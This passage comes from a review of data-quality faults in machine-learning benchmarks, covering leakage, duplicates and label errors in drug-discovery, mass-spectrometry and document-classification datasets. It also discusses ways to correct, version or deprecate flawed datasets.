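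Each row in the drug-target sets pairs a drug with a protein, so a drug can appear in training with one protein and in the test set with another. This overlap makes these sets look the worst in the table, but it is legitimate if the model's purpose is to predict how known drugs act on new proteins. Exact pairs rarely recurred, with a worst case of 85 pairs, or 0.174 per cent of a dataset. Schuh and colleagues present their measures as diagnostic indicators and leave users to judge whether a split suits their claim.

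### Whether these faults change the winner

To measure how such faults affect scores, Schuh and colleagues added them to 41 datasets and retrained a random forest, LightGBM and a simple neural network. At the highest fault level, copying test rows into the training data raised the AUC by 0.177 on average. Adding contradictory copies of training rows lowered it by 0.317, and assigning labels at random by 0.329. Artificial activity cliffs lowered it by only 0.023, perhaps because the procedure left a row unchanged if it had no similar neighbour.

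The size of these effects is weak evidence about the real benchmarks, because the largest dose was 100 per cent, at which every test row is in the training data or every training row has a contradictory copy.

In a second, more informative experiment on 28 datasets, the researchers kept the predictions of six models fixed and changed only which test molecules counted towards the score. Of the test rows, 59.2 per cent had no flag, 31.5 per cent shared a core structure with a training molecule, 7.1 per cent were close relatives of one, 1.3 per cent were exact copies and 0.9 per cent had duplicate or conflicting labels.

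The original leader remained first on 23 of the 28 datasets when only unflagged molecules counted, so copies and conflicts seldom determined the winner. When copies and close relatives made up 75 per cent of the test set, the original leader's chance of coming first was below 50 per cent on 20 datasets. Random test sets of the same size also gave unstable rankings, so small samples explain some of this change.

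Label conflicts had the clearest effect. Schuh and colleagues could build test sets with many conflicts for 14 datasets, and on 12 of them the original leader had less than a 50% chance of staying first. Kendall's tau between the new and original rankings averaged 0.33.

The drug-discovery audits do not count test molecules as errors just because they closely resemble training molecules. A chemist who improves a known drug in small steps needs predictions for such molecules, but good scores on them are weak evidence that a model works on new kinds of compounds.

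### Memorisation in LIT-PCBA

LIT-PCBA is a benchmark for virtual screening, in which a model ranks a large library of molecules so that those active against a given protein come near the top. It has 15 target proteins, each with a training set, a validation set used as the final test, and a few query molecules known to bind to it.

In *Data Leakage and Redundancy in the LIT-PCBA Benchmark*, Huang, Knight and Naprienko (2025) found 2,491 inactive molecules in both the training and validation sets. They counted molecules as identical if they differed only in stereochemistry, the arrangement of atoms in space that distinguishes mirror images. Mirror images can have different effects in the body, but LIT-PCBA has only 202 groups of such molecules with conflicting labels, so a model trained on it gains little accuracy by distinguishing them.

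The 2,491 molecules are less than 1 per cent of the dataset's 382,856 distinct molecules, and recognising them helps a model little because almost everything in the library is inactive. Closely related active molecules matter more because the task is to find actives. Huang and colleagues found over 350 pairs of actives with a similarity of at least 0.6, split between the training and validation sets. But 323 of these pairs belong to a single target, ALDH1, and they list none for nine of the 15 targets.

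The audit included a baseline that learns nothing, built to show that the benchmark rewards memorisation. It scores each validation molecule by its similarity to the closest active in the training set. The metric was the enrichment factor, which is the share of all actives that appear in the top 1 per cent of the ranking, divided by 1 per cent. Random ranking gives about 1. The baseline's median across targets was 4.15, the same as that of two models from CHEESE, a published system that compares molecules' three-dimensional shapes and related features. The CHEESE models had higher means, at 4.66 and 5.21, than the baseline, at 4.35.

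This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of leakage. The CHEESE models compared molecules only with the query molecules, whereas the baseline also used the training actives, of which ALDH1 alone has 4,020. When limited to the query molecules, the baseline's method had a median of 1.30. Searching for molecules similar to known actives is also a legitimate way to find new ones. The baseline doesn't use inactive molecules, so the 2,491 duplicates can't explain its score.

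Some targets also have too few actives to measure a model's performance reliably. OPRK1 has six in its validation set, so a model that ranks one of them in the top 1 per cent gets an enrichment factor of 16.67, and a model that just misses gets 0. Huang and colleagues had planned to publish a corrected LIT-PCBA but decided the necessary changes would amount to building a new benchmark.

### Attempts to reproduce the TDC leaders

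People can also misuse sound data. TDC runs 22 public leaderboards for models that predict how the body absorbs, distributes, breaks down and excretes a drug, and whether the drug is toxic. *An End-User Audit of Reproducibility, Data Leakage, and Overfitting* (Koleiev, Stratiichuk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the top three models from each leaderboard, ten different models in all, could be run using only the published papers, code and instructions.

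| Models | Outcome |
|---|---|
| CaliciBoost, MapLight, MapLight + GNN | Passed every check |
| CFA | Links to the code no longer worked |
| ADMETrix, SimGCN | Instructions did not produce a working installation |
| ZairaChem | Installed, but crashed when run |
| MiniMol | Pretraining data included versions of test molecules |
| GradientBoost, XGBoost | Developer tuned the settings partly on test molecules |

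The four models that did not run may still be good. Koleiev and colleagues chose not to ask the developers for help because they wanted to know what an ordinary user could do alone.

MiniMol ranked first on seven leaderboards. Its developers had tried to remove TDC's test molecules from about six million pretraining molecules by matching standard SMILES strings. The matching missed molecules such as the drug danazol, whose stereochemistry was recorded in one dataset and missing from the other. Koleiev and colleagues did not measure how much the test molecules left in the pretraining data helped MiniMol.

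For GradientBoost and XGBoost, a mistaken function call split the whole dataset again before tuning, which put some test molecules in the validation set. Correcting the mistake moved GradientBoost from first to third on one leaderboard and XGBoost from second to eighth on another.

Koleiev and colleagues also tested how much a model's leaderboard rank can improve if its developers tune it on the public test set. They tuned their own LightGBM models once on the training data and once on the test data. The models tuned on training data reached the top three on two of the 22 leaderboards, compared with ten for those tuned on test data. On one leaderboard, tuning on the test set moved the model from 14th place to first.

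The models belong to Receptor.AI, where members of the team work. The paper presents the properly tuned version as an example of fair evaluation, but the rank it reports for each leaderboard is the best of three variants, which means the variant was chosen using test-set results.

TDC's organisers are partly to blame, because they publish the test labels and don't number dataset versions. Both MapLight models scored far worse than their published results on the bioavailability leaderboard, and without version numbers nobody can tell whether the data had changed in the meantime.

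### MassSpecGym and its users

A mass spectrometer breaks molecules into fragments and measures their masses. In MassSpecGym, models use the resulting spectrum to identify the original molecule, either by choosing from a list of candidates or by generating a structure from scratch. In *MassSpecGym in the Wild*, Liu, Bushuiev and colleagues (2026) reviewed 26 papers that reported results on the benchmark in its first year and found evaluation problems in at least 18. Several of the reviewers had created the benchmark, and some of the faults they found were their own mistakes.

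The most striking fault in the data was that the formatting of the SMILES strings revealed the correct molecules. Their strings came from various databases and kept their original styles, while a program had written all the wrong candidates in one style. A classifier given only the strings, without any spectra, chose the correct molecule 99.66 per cent of the time. Formatting all the strings the same way reduced this to 8.20 per cent, still well above the 3.06 per cent expected from random guessing.

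Even after that repair, choosing the candidate that the chemical database PubChem lists first is right 49.98 per cent of the time, presumably because molecules with measured spectra tend to be well known. Liu and colleagues regard this shortcut as an unsolved problem in the benchmark's design.

Users introduced other errors. One track of the benchmark withholds the molecule's chemical formula, but some researchers gave it to their models. Knowing the formula raises the success rate of random guessing from 0.43 to 12.98 per cent.

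Synthetic training spectra can also leak information if their simulator was trained on test molecules. Liu and colleagues tested this with MIST, a widely used model that predicts a molecule's substructures from its spectrum. Without synthetic spectra, MIST chose the correct candidate 9.57 per cent of the time. Leak-free synthetic spectra raised this to 40.31 per cent and the leakiest version to 47.01 per cent, so most of the gain did not come from leakage.

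The largest distortion spread through one saved version of MIST, on which several teams had built structure generators. Liu and colleagues combined that version with a generator called MolForge. The combination produced the correct molecule 31.75 per cent of the time when it processed 24 spectra together, but only 10.73 per cent when it processed them one by one. With a newly trained MIST without leaks, the figure was 3.29 per cent. They could not reproduce the high score from the documented training procedure, and they describe that score as consistent with leakage.

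Some of the reviewers had also developed FRIGID, another generator. Its reported accuracy fell from 18.29 to 9.05 per cent after they replaced a component trained on molecules selected for their resemblance to the test set. Liu and colleagues conclude that the corrections to the generation leaderboard changed the methods' scores much more than their ranking.

### Five problems in RVL-CDIP

RVL-CDIP is a collection of 400,000 scanned pages in 16 categories, such as letter, invoice and resume. The pages come from documents that tobacco companies disclosed in US litigation. The task is to name the category of each page, and the best reported accuracy is 98.8 per cent. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, found five problems that affect the scores:

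| Problem | Extent | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, missing or ambiguous categories | About 10.5% of pages | Correcting the labels and retraining adds 2.7 to 4.5 points |
| Close matches between test and training pages | 35.2% of test pages | Leaving out these test pages costs 1.8 to 4.2 points |
| Identification codes stamped on pages for the litigation | 92% of sampled pages | Erasing them from test pages costs most models 0.1 to 4.8 points, and one, Donut, 11 |
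| One industry, and nothing after 2006 | The whole dataset | Image models lose 21.6 to 27.9 points on documents from elsewhere |
| No standard text for models that read words | The whole dataset | Changing the text-recognition program shifts accuracy by 4.1 to 8.3 points |

Seven student volunteers spent about two years checking every label. They found that 5.17 per cent of pages fit none of the 16 categories, 3.84 per cent were labelled with the wrong category, and 1.49 per cent fit more than one. The error rate ranged from 1.5 per cent for resumes to 31.3 per cent for letters.

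RVL-CDIP's creators never defined its categories, so Larson and Leach had to write definitions, and some of the errors depend on how those definitions separate the categories. They moved 3,878 letters to other categories, 3,253 of them to memos, although their guidelines describe the boundary between letters and memos as frequently unclear.

A model with 98.8 per cent accuracy must reproduce most of the wrong labels. Larson and Leach observed this with LayoutLMv3, a model that uses a page's image, words and layout. On the 1,166 test pages they moved to another category, it chose the old label 75.8 per cent of the time and the corrected one 15.7 per cent.

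Automatic label checking works badly on RVL-CDIP. A common method, confident learning, trains a model on the existing labels and flags those that conflict with its confident predictions. It can find occasional errors, but if annotators have consistently filed memos under letters, the model learns to do the same. On the test set, the method estimated an error rate of 2.0 to 6.0 per cent, while human review found faulty or uncertain labels on 11.8 per cent of pages.

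Checking a sample by hand gives a much better estimate of the error rate. Larson and colleagues had earlier reviewed 16,000 training pages and estimated that 8.1 per cent were mislabelled, not counting pages with several valid labels. The full review put the figure for the training set at 8.97 per cent. A curator who only needs the error rate could therefore avoid most of the two-year review, but correcting the labels requires checking every page.

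#### Matching pages and identification codes

The count of close matches includes different pages based on one template, such as two orders written on the same purchase order form. Whether these are a fault depends on the use, because a company sorting its own invoices will keep seeing the same templates. The matches are least common among file folders (2.0 per cent) and most common among product specifications (82.2 per cent). The validation set has almost the same overall rate as the test set, which suggests that the repeats were already in the collection when its creators split it and that another random split would not remove them.

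Larson and Leach tested whether accuracy fell without these pages simply because the remaining pages are harder. They used models that had never trained on RVL-CDIP, and the accuracy of the six main ones changed by between −0.6 and +1.4 points. The remaining pages are therefore not harder in general, and the models that did train on RVL-CDIP had benefited from seeing the matches.

The identification codes number the pages for legal reference. Pages with neighbouring numbers tend to be of the same type, perhaps because the companies filed them together. A model given only features of the code, such as its digits and position, was 69.2 per cent accurate, compared with about 6 per cent for guessing. Image models relied on the codes most when the page didn't support its label. Erasing the codes lowered their accuracy by 11.6 to 18.3 points on pages whose labels were ambiguous or impossible to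 correct, but by only 2.2 to 3.6 points on the rest.

#### What changes after the repairs

Larson and Leach retrained 13 models on data with corrected labels and the codes removed, then tested them without the matching pages. Every model scored 0.9 to 2.9 points higher than on the original benchmark, because correcting the labels raised scores more than the other repairs lowered them. LayoutLMv3 stayed in first place, rising from 94.8 to 96.5 per cent. A linear model that uses word counts and image features moved past LayoutLM, an earlier version of LayoutLMv3, into second place.

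The choice of documents affected the ranking more. On 1,002 mostly newer pages from outside the tobacco industry, LayoutLMv3 trained on the original labels fell to 83.7 per cent, while LayoutLM reached 91.0 per cent. Retraining on the corrected labels raised LayoutLMv3 to 97.2 per cent and LayoutLM to 96.7 per cent.

The choice of text-recognition program also affects scores more than many of the advances reported on the benchmark. Successive versions of LayoutLM differ by 0.19 to 0.82 points, far less than the difference in scores between two text-recognition programs. Four of the 23 papers that needed such a program did not clearly identify the one they used.

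#### Personal data

RVL-CDIP also contains personal data on 15,956 pages, including 2,342 US Social Security numbers. Many of the numbers appear on resumes and employment forms from a time when employers routinely used them to identify staff. Four automatic detectors found between 70 and 97 per cent of the documents with Social Security numbers, so Larson and Leach relied on annotators.

Researchers replaced most of the personal data with invented values in a matching typeface and blanked out the rest. In a test on 445 resumes, the changes did not alter any of a classifier's predictions. This suggests that page classification alone does not require the original personal data.

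### Comparison with the tabular audits

Many of these faults have close parallels in tabular datasets. The litigation codes and inconsistent SMILES formatting reveal the answer, as the blank cells in uz_fintech revealed defaults. All three come from how the data was assembled and would not help a model in real use. Like many public tables, the tobacco documents were collected for another purpose, and nobody chose them to represent the pages an office needs to sort today.

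Duplicates are harder to define for molecules than for most tables. Two molecular strings can differ because they describe different substances or because one database left out the stereochemistry, and a program needs chemical rules to tell these cases apart. Molecules can also be similar without being identical, so curators have to decide how different a test molecule must be from the training molecules to count as new. In the tabular audits, a more common question was whether the test rows came later than the training rows.

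The tabular audits focused much less on label errors and inspected whole datasets rather than individual labels. Many tabular targets record an event, such as a loan default, which leaves less room for interpretation than classifying a document as a letter or a memo. But errors in the source records or in later processing would still be hard to see, and none of the three large tabular audits estimated how common they are.

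## Correcting, versioning and retiring flawed datasets

Researchers often keep using a dataset after someone has found and even fixed its faults. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are popular collections of small labelled images. Luccioni, Corry and colleagues (2022), in *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets*, describe a study that found that up to 10 per cent of the test images had duplicates in the training sets. The team behind that study replaced the duplicates with new images and released the result as ciFAIR, but other researchers continued to use the originals.

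### Why known faults persist

Researchers need scores they can compare with earlier ones, so anyone who switches to ciFAIR has to rerun every older method or give up the comparison. In *Deprecating Benchmarks*, San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues (2025) add that changing a benchmark can invalidate claims that companies have already made about their models. The benchmark's developers may also resist changes to protect their earlier work and their reputations.

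However, keeping a flawed dataset doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Erickson and colleagues reviewed 13 earlier benchmark studies and found that the studies often used different features, preprocessing or even targets for a dataset with the same name and source. Many comparisons between the published scores were therefore already invalid.

New suites also reuse datasets from old ones, but corrections to those datasets seldom reach the new suites. The team that finds a leak usually reports it in its own paper, which someone downloading the dataset from a repository may never see.

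Often nobody has the job of maintaining a dataset. Luccioni and colleagues point out that grants end, research teams change and maintenance earns little credit. Longjohn and colleagues say that some general repositories, such as Zenodo and Mendeley, are run as storage services and do not review data at all.

### Withdrawing a dataset

Deprecating a dataset means announcing that people should stop using it. Luccioni and colleagues examined six image and video datasets that their creators had wholly or partly withdrawn, mostly after criticism over privacy, consent or offensive content. Three disappeared from their websites, which gave no explanation. Tiny Images was the only one whose creators explicitly asked researchers to stop using it and delete their copies.

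Microsoft removed MS-Celeb-1M, a large collection of face images, in April 2019, but deleting the original had limited effect. Within two months somebody had uploaded a copy to another site, and researchers went on to use the data in hundreds of published papers.

Luccioni and colleagues propose that creators publish a report with six parts when they withdraw a dataset:

- **Reasons:** why they are withdrawing it, and what the risks are.
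- **Execution:** how they will restrict access and notify users, and which derived datasets have the same problem.
- **Appeals:** how users can object, and who will answer them.
- **Timeline:** when each step will happen.
- **Later access:** who may still use the data, for example to audit models trained on it.
- **Publication check:** a requirement that authors confirm to conferences that they haven't used withdrawn data.

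Luccioni and colleagues propose giving each dataset a digital object identifier (DOI), a fixed reference that still leads to a record after the data are gone, so that the report would remain available. They cite a survey in which only about 3 per cent of computer-vision datasets had a DOI. They also want a body such as NeurIPS to run a central list of withdrawn datasets.

Parts of this framework are now in use. In April 2023, NeurIPS announced a code of ethics under which authors should not use datasets that their creators have taken down, except for audits or critical assessment (NeurIPS, 2023). NeurIPS also refers authors to a list of deprecated datasets. The rule on withdrawn datasets would not have stopped anyone from using the leaky tables in the Grinsztajn et al. collection, because other researchers found the leaks and the creators had not withdrawn the tables.

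In *About Datasets*, a help page for paper authors, Kellenberger advises against using withdrawn datasets but makes an exception when a fair comparison would otherwise be impossible. Authors must then justify their choice in detail.

Repositories have done less. Papers with Code put a warning on its page for Tiny Images, and Kaggle and Hugging Face issue DOIs. But in 2024 Longjohn and colleagues found no standard process for withdrawing a dataset, and a year later San Joaquin and colleagues still saw a lack of guidance on when and how to retire benchmarks. *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets*, also from 2025, recommends the 2022 framework, but that doesn't show that anyone follows it.

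The technical side should not be difficult. A Luxembourg data catalogue described in LNDS's *Deprecate datasets* lets its managers mark an entry as deprecated while keeping the record for reference. Machine learning repositories have also adopted a common machine-readable format, Croissant, for other information about datasets. *CroissantMiner* (2026) reports that more than 700,000 datasets on Hugging Face, Kaggle, OpenML and Dataverse have descriptions in Croissant, which NeurIPS now requires for new datasets.

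The scikit-learn library came close to the full procedure when it retired Boston Housing. Its maintainers gave a reason, set a date for removal and recommended replacements. They could do this because users loaded the data through a function the maintainers controlled, and nobody has that control over a table with copies on several sites.

### Choosing a repair

Withdrawal is the most drastic remedy. San Joaquin and colleagues distinguish it from partial deprecation, in which maintainers correct or remove the faulty part and keep the rest. They suggest partial deprecation for leaked data or a modest number of wrong labels, and full deprecation when the task itself has become irrelevant. For the faults in tabular suites, a curator has five main choices:

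| Choice | Example | Effect on published scores |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a column | The second target in sulfur | Old scores no longer apply, and every model needs retraining |
| Change the split | Keeping each molecule's rows together in musk | The same, and the new scores answer a different question |
| Restore the raw source | The unprocessed crime records behind seattlecrime6 | The features, rows and target may all change, so it is in effect a new dataset |
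| Exclude the dataset | medical_charges | Scores on other datasets still hold, but the suite's average changes |
| Keep it with a warning | artificial-characters in the rerun of TabZilla | All comparisons remain possible, including the misleading ones |

Exclusion is the cheapest way to correct a ranking if the original team published its scores for each dataset. Suppose model A leads model B by an average of D points over n datasets, and by d points on the flawed one. Without that dataset, A's average lead is:

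(nD − d) / (n − 1)

If model A leads model B by an average of 0.5 points across ten datasets, but by 8 points on one of them that has leakage, removing that dataset changes A's average lead to (5 − 8) / 9, or about −0.33 points. This puts B ahead without retraining either model.

A fault that affects only the test rows takes little computation to fix if somebody has saved the models' predictions. Curators can correct a wrong label or drop a duplicate, then rescore the saved predictions. If the fault is also in the training data, the models have to be retrained.

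### Tox21 and its altered copies

Tox21 is an example of a benchmark that people changed without giving the new version a distinct name. Entrants in the Tox21 Data Challenge of 2014–2015 had to predict how molecules would behave in 12 laboratory tests related to toxicity. About a third of the labels were missing because not every molecule went through every test and some results were inconclusive. The winner, DeepTox, used an ensemble of neural networks and helped popularise deep learning in drug discovery.

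Ebner, Bartmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Progress in Drug Discovery*, traced how later benchmarks changed the data. MoleculeNet left out the challenge's validation and test molecules and made new splits from its training set alone:

| | Original challenge | MoleculeNet version |
|---|---|---|
| Training molecules | 8,043 | 6,258 |
| Validation molecules | 296 | 782 |
| Test molecules | 646 | 783 |
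| Split | One, set by the organisers | Random, scaffold or stratified |
| Repeated measurements of a molecule | Kept separately | Merged, with "active" overriding "inactive" |

The original test was deliberately hard. Many of its molecules had no close relative in the training data, and different laboratories had measured them. The new splits lost both the original test molecules and the difference between laboratories.

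The DeepChem software library then filled the missing labels with zeros, the same value it uses for "inactive". It supplied a mask, a separate record of which zeros to ignore. Therapeutics Data Commons (TDC) adopted this version but appears to have dropped the mask. Training a model on TDC's copy therefore treats a molecule as inactive in every test that gave no usable result for it.

To measure the effect, Ebner and colleagues trained random forests with identical settings on each version, using ten random seeds. Scores on MoleculeNet's own test sets varied substantially with the split and differed significantly from the same models' scores on the original test set. When they evaluated all the MoleculeNet-trained models on the original test set, most of the differences between them disappeared, so the choice of split had affected the reported scores much more than the models themselves.

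Models trained on the original data did consistently better on the original test, probably because they had more molecules to learn from. Ignoring the mask during training also changed the scores significantly on two of the three MoleculeNet splits.

### What the restored leaderboard shows

Ebner and colleagues put the original training data back online and built a leaderboard around the original test set. Developers host their model on Hugging Face, and the leaderboard's software sends it the 647 test entries as SMILES strings. The model returns a prediction for each of the 12 laboratory tests, and the software calculates the average AUC. Developers must also supply a training script and a description of the model, and an administrator checks each submission before it appears on the leaderboard.

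DeepTox still ranks first. CLAMP, a pretrained model that converts molecules into numbers for a random forest, is second, and a type of neural network introduced in 2017 is third. CheMeleon, a newer pretrained model from an outside team, is fourth. An ordinary random forest is fifth, ahead of XGBoost. In a statistical comparison, DeepTox was better than the models ranked third to fifth by a practically meaningful margin, but there was no clear difference between DeepTox and CLAMP.

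The leaderboard doesn't prove that toxicity prediction has failed to improve for a decade. It includes only a few recent models, and Ebner and colleagues describe it as an initial collection. Team member Günter Klambauer helped develop all three leading methods, so the team probably knew how to tune them well. Outside entries that resembled the team's own models scored worse, which suggests that skill in tuning affects the ranking.

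Ten years of published Tox21 scores can't establish how much progress there has been, because they come from different tests. At least three outside entries have joined the leaderboard since its release. One developer had trained their entry on the altered MoleculeNet version, so the altered data still affect results on the restored test.

### TabArena and DataFoundry

Erickson and colleagues run TabArena like an open-source software project, with version numbers and maintainers from several institutions. Contributors follow separate procedures to add a dataset, add a model or submit results to the public leaderboard.

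A model contributed to TabArena has to fit a common programming framework, which has automatic tests and handles preprocessing, validation and tuning in the same way for every model. For a model that needs tuning, TabArena tries the default settings and 200 random alternatives, using eight-fold cross-validation and a one-hour limit per setting on each training split. The maintainers consulted many of the models' developers about which settings to search, so that a weak result is less likely to reflect poor tuning.

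The first version of TabArena compared 16 models on 51 datasets and took about 15 years of computing time. TabArena stores the results, so someone with a new model needs to run only that model. It also stores the predictions, which lets maintainers recalculate scores after correcting test labels or choosing another metric.

Other researchers can challenge the published notes on each dataset, and the suite has already changed as it has grown. *Beyond IID* built BeyondArena on TabArena's software, modifying the models to handle larger tables and categories absent from the training data. BeyondArena's curators rechecked TabArena's datasets and left out two. Many of the same people work on both suites, so this is weaker evidence of use than adoption by a separate group would be.

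BeyondArena's curators keep their records in DataFoundry, a Python package with one notebook for each dataset. Each notebook contains the code that corrects the source file's metadata, processes its columns, runs checks, makes the splits and exports the benchmark table. A separate machine-readable record lists the target, the splits, any column that identifies groups or times, and the curators' notes on oddities in the data.

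Such a record would have prevented some of the failures in older suites. OpenML's warning about the taxi total was in a text description, which programs could not act on. In DataFoundry, a curator would delete the column in the notebook, and every later user would get the repaired table. The exported files can also go to OpenML, Kaggle or Hugging Face, though a copy there could lose its link to the notebook.

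### MassSpecGym v1.5

Liu and colleagues released MassSpecGym v1.5 to repair the faults that they had found in the first year of the mass-spectrometry benchmark. It includes:

- one standard format for all molecular strings, so that formatting no longer reveals the correct answer;
- two pretraining collections, of 2.5 million and 50 million molecules, without any molecule that has a similarity of 0.7 or more to a test molecule;
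- a corrected version of the MIST model;
- a program that predicts chemical formulas and has not been trained on test data, for the track that withholds the formula;
- standard code for the metrics, because different settings could reorder the leaderboard even when the predictions stayed the same.

The correction to MIST concerned a small programming error. Spectra have different lengths, so software that processes several together pads the shorter ones with blanks. MIST should have ignored the blanks, but its code gave them extra weight. Other teams had copied the model, including the error, into their own systems.

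The new leaderboards show inflated and corrected results side by side, so a reader who finds an old score in a paper can see why it no longer counts. One method that appeared to choose the right molecule 82.41 per cent of the time scores 6.70 per cent with standard formatting.

Some repairs will need another version. In v1.5, a program that ignores the spectrum can still often pick the correct molecule. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which such a program performed close to random guessing when the candidates were more closely matched. Switching to more closely matched candidates would change the test and make the v1.5 scores obsolete too.

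The revised results for FRIGID already use the new MIST. Version 1.5 also includes a workflow in which AI agents audit new methods and update the leaderboard, but Liu and colleagues do not report how many errors the agents miss.

### Default tasks in repositories

A benchmark's maintainers can repair only their own copy of a dataset. Tschalzev and colleagues want OpenML to attach a recommended default task to each raw dataset, so that the advice reaches anyone who downloads it. For the New York taxi data, the seven elements they propose might look like this:

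| Element | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Target | The tip |
| Preprocessing | Remove the total and add the ride's duration |
| Training and test split | Random, for estimating tips on other rides in the same month |
| Validation | Five-fold cross-validation |
| Metric | R² |
| Post-processing | Replace negative predictions with zero |
| Strong baseline | LightGBM, with an R² of about 0.62 |

With the baseline, reviewers would have spotted weak results quickly. LightGBM scored only 0.57 on the leaky version of this dataset, so a new method that reached 0.58 might have looked like an advance. A reviewer who saw the default task would know that an ordinary model could do better without the leak. OpenML already has leaderboards, but Tschalzev and colleagues found that the latest entries for most datasets were several years old.

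Naming the target would also prevent the more basic mistake of predicting the wrong column. UCI's Liver Disorders dataset contains blood-test results and a record of how much alcohol each person drinks, which is the intended target. Its last column only assigns rows to the training or test set, but Longjohn and colleagues report that many highly cited papers treated it as the target. Those papers' models were therefore trained to predict which set each row belonged to.

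Writing default tasks for every dataset on OpenML would take a huge amount of work. Tschalzev and colleagues suggest starting with the AutoML Benchmark, marking approved entries as "verified" and sharing the work of updating the baselines. Researchers could still define other tasks for other purposes. TabArena and BeyondArena now provide most of the seven elements for their own datasets, but in separate software, which doesn't help someone who finds an old table on OpenML.

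### Objections to living benchmarks

Manual review is slow, and *Beyond IID* calls its own curation extremely labour-intensive. Automated tests like PaMIR's can stop a known fault from returning, but somebody has to find it first. Longjohn and colleagues suggest that repositories copy volunteer-run journals, with editors who recruit a specialist to review each dataset. That would spread the work, though it depends on researchers getting credit for it. The effort is also easier to justify when many teams reuse one careful review instead of each finding the same leak themselves.

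A more serious objection is that changing a suite breaks old comparisons. Two models tested a year apart may have faced different datasets, and rerunning all the older models is expensive. Version numbers partly solve this, because a paper can state which version it used and maintainers can keep old versions available. San Joaquin and colleagues suggest assuming that any model tested before an update used the previous version. But people keep using old copies long after a better one is available, as the outside entry trained on MoleculeNet's copy of Tox21 shows, so authors should state the version instead.

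Even without official updates, a benchmark can split into several incompatible tests under one name, as Tox21 did. A sensible compromise is to freeze each version for a fixed period, collect corrections, and release them in one update with new scores for the main models.

Maintainers also gain power over what counts as progress. They choose the datasets, the metric and the time limit, so a model that needs more than an hour per setting will look worse on TabArena than it might in practice. Some maintainers of TabArena and BeyondArena build models that compete on those leaderboards, and the team that approves entries for Tox21 also builds competing models. San Joaquin and colleagues recommend a formal appeals process and a review board of independent experts. They would also let public bodies, such as the European Union's AI Office, publish lists of deprecated benchmarks. This would reduce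 the influence of model developers but give regulators a say in technical disputes.

The curators of a static suite had the same power when they chose its datasets, and users have no way to appeal once those curators have moved on. With a living benchmark, critics can at least ask for a change. If the maintainers refuse, critics can use the public code and stored results to publish a ranking without the disputed dataset.
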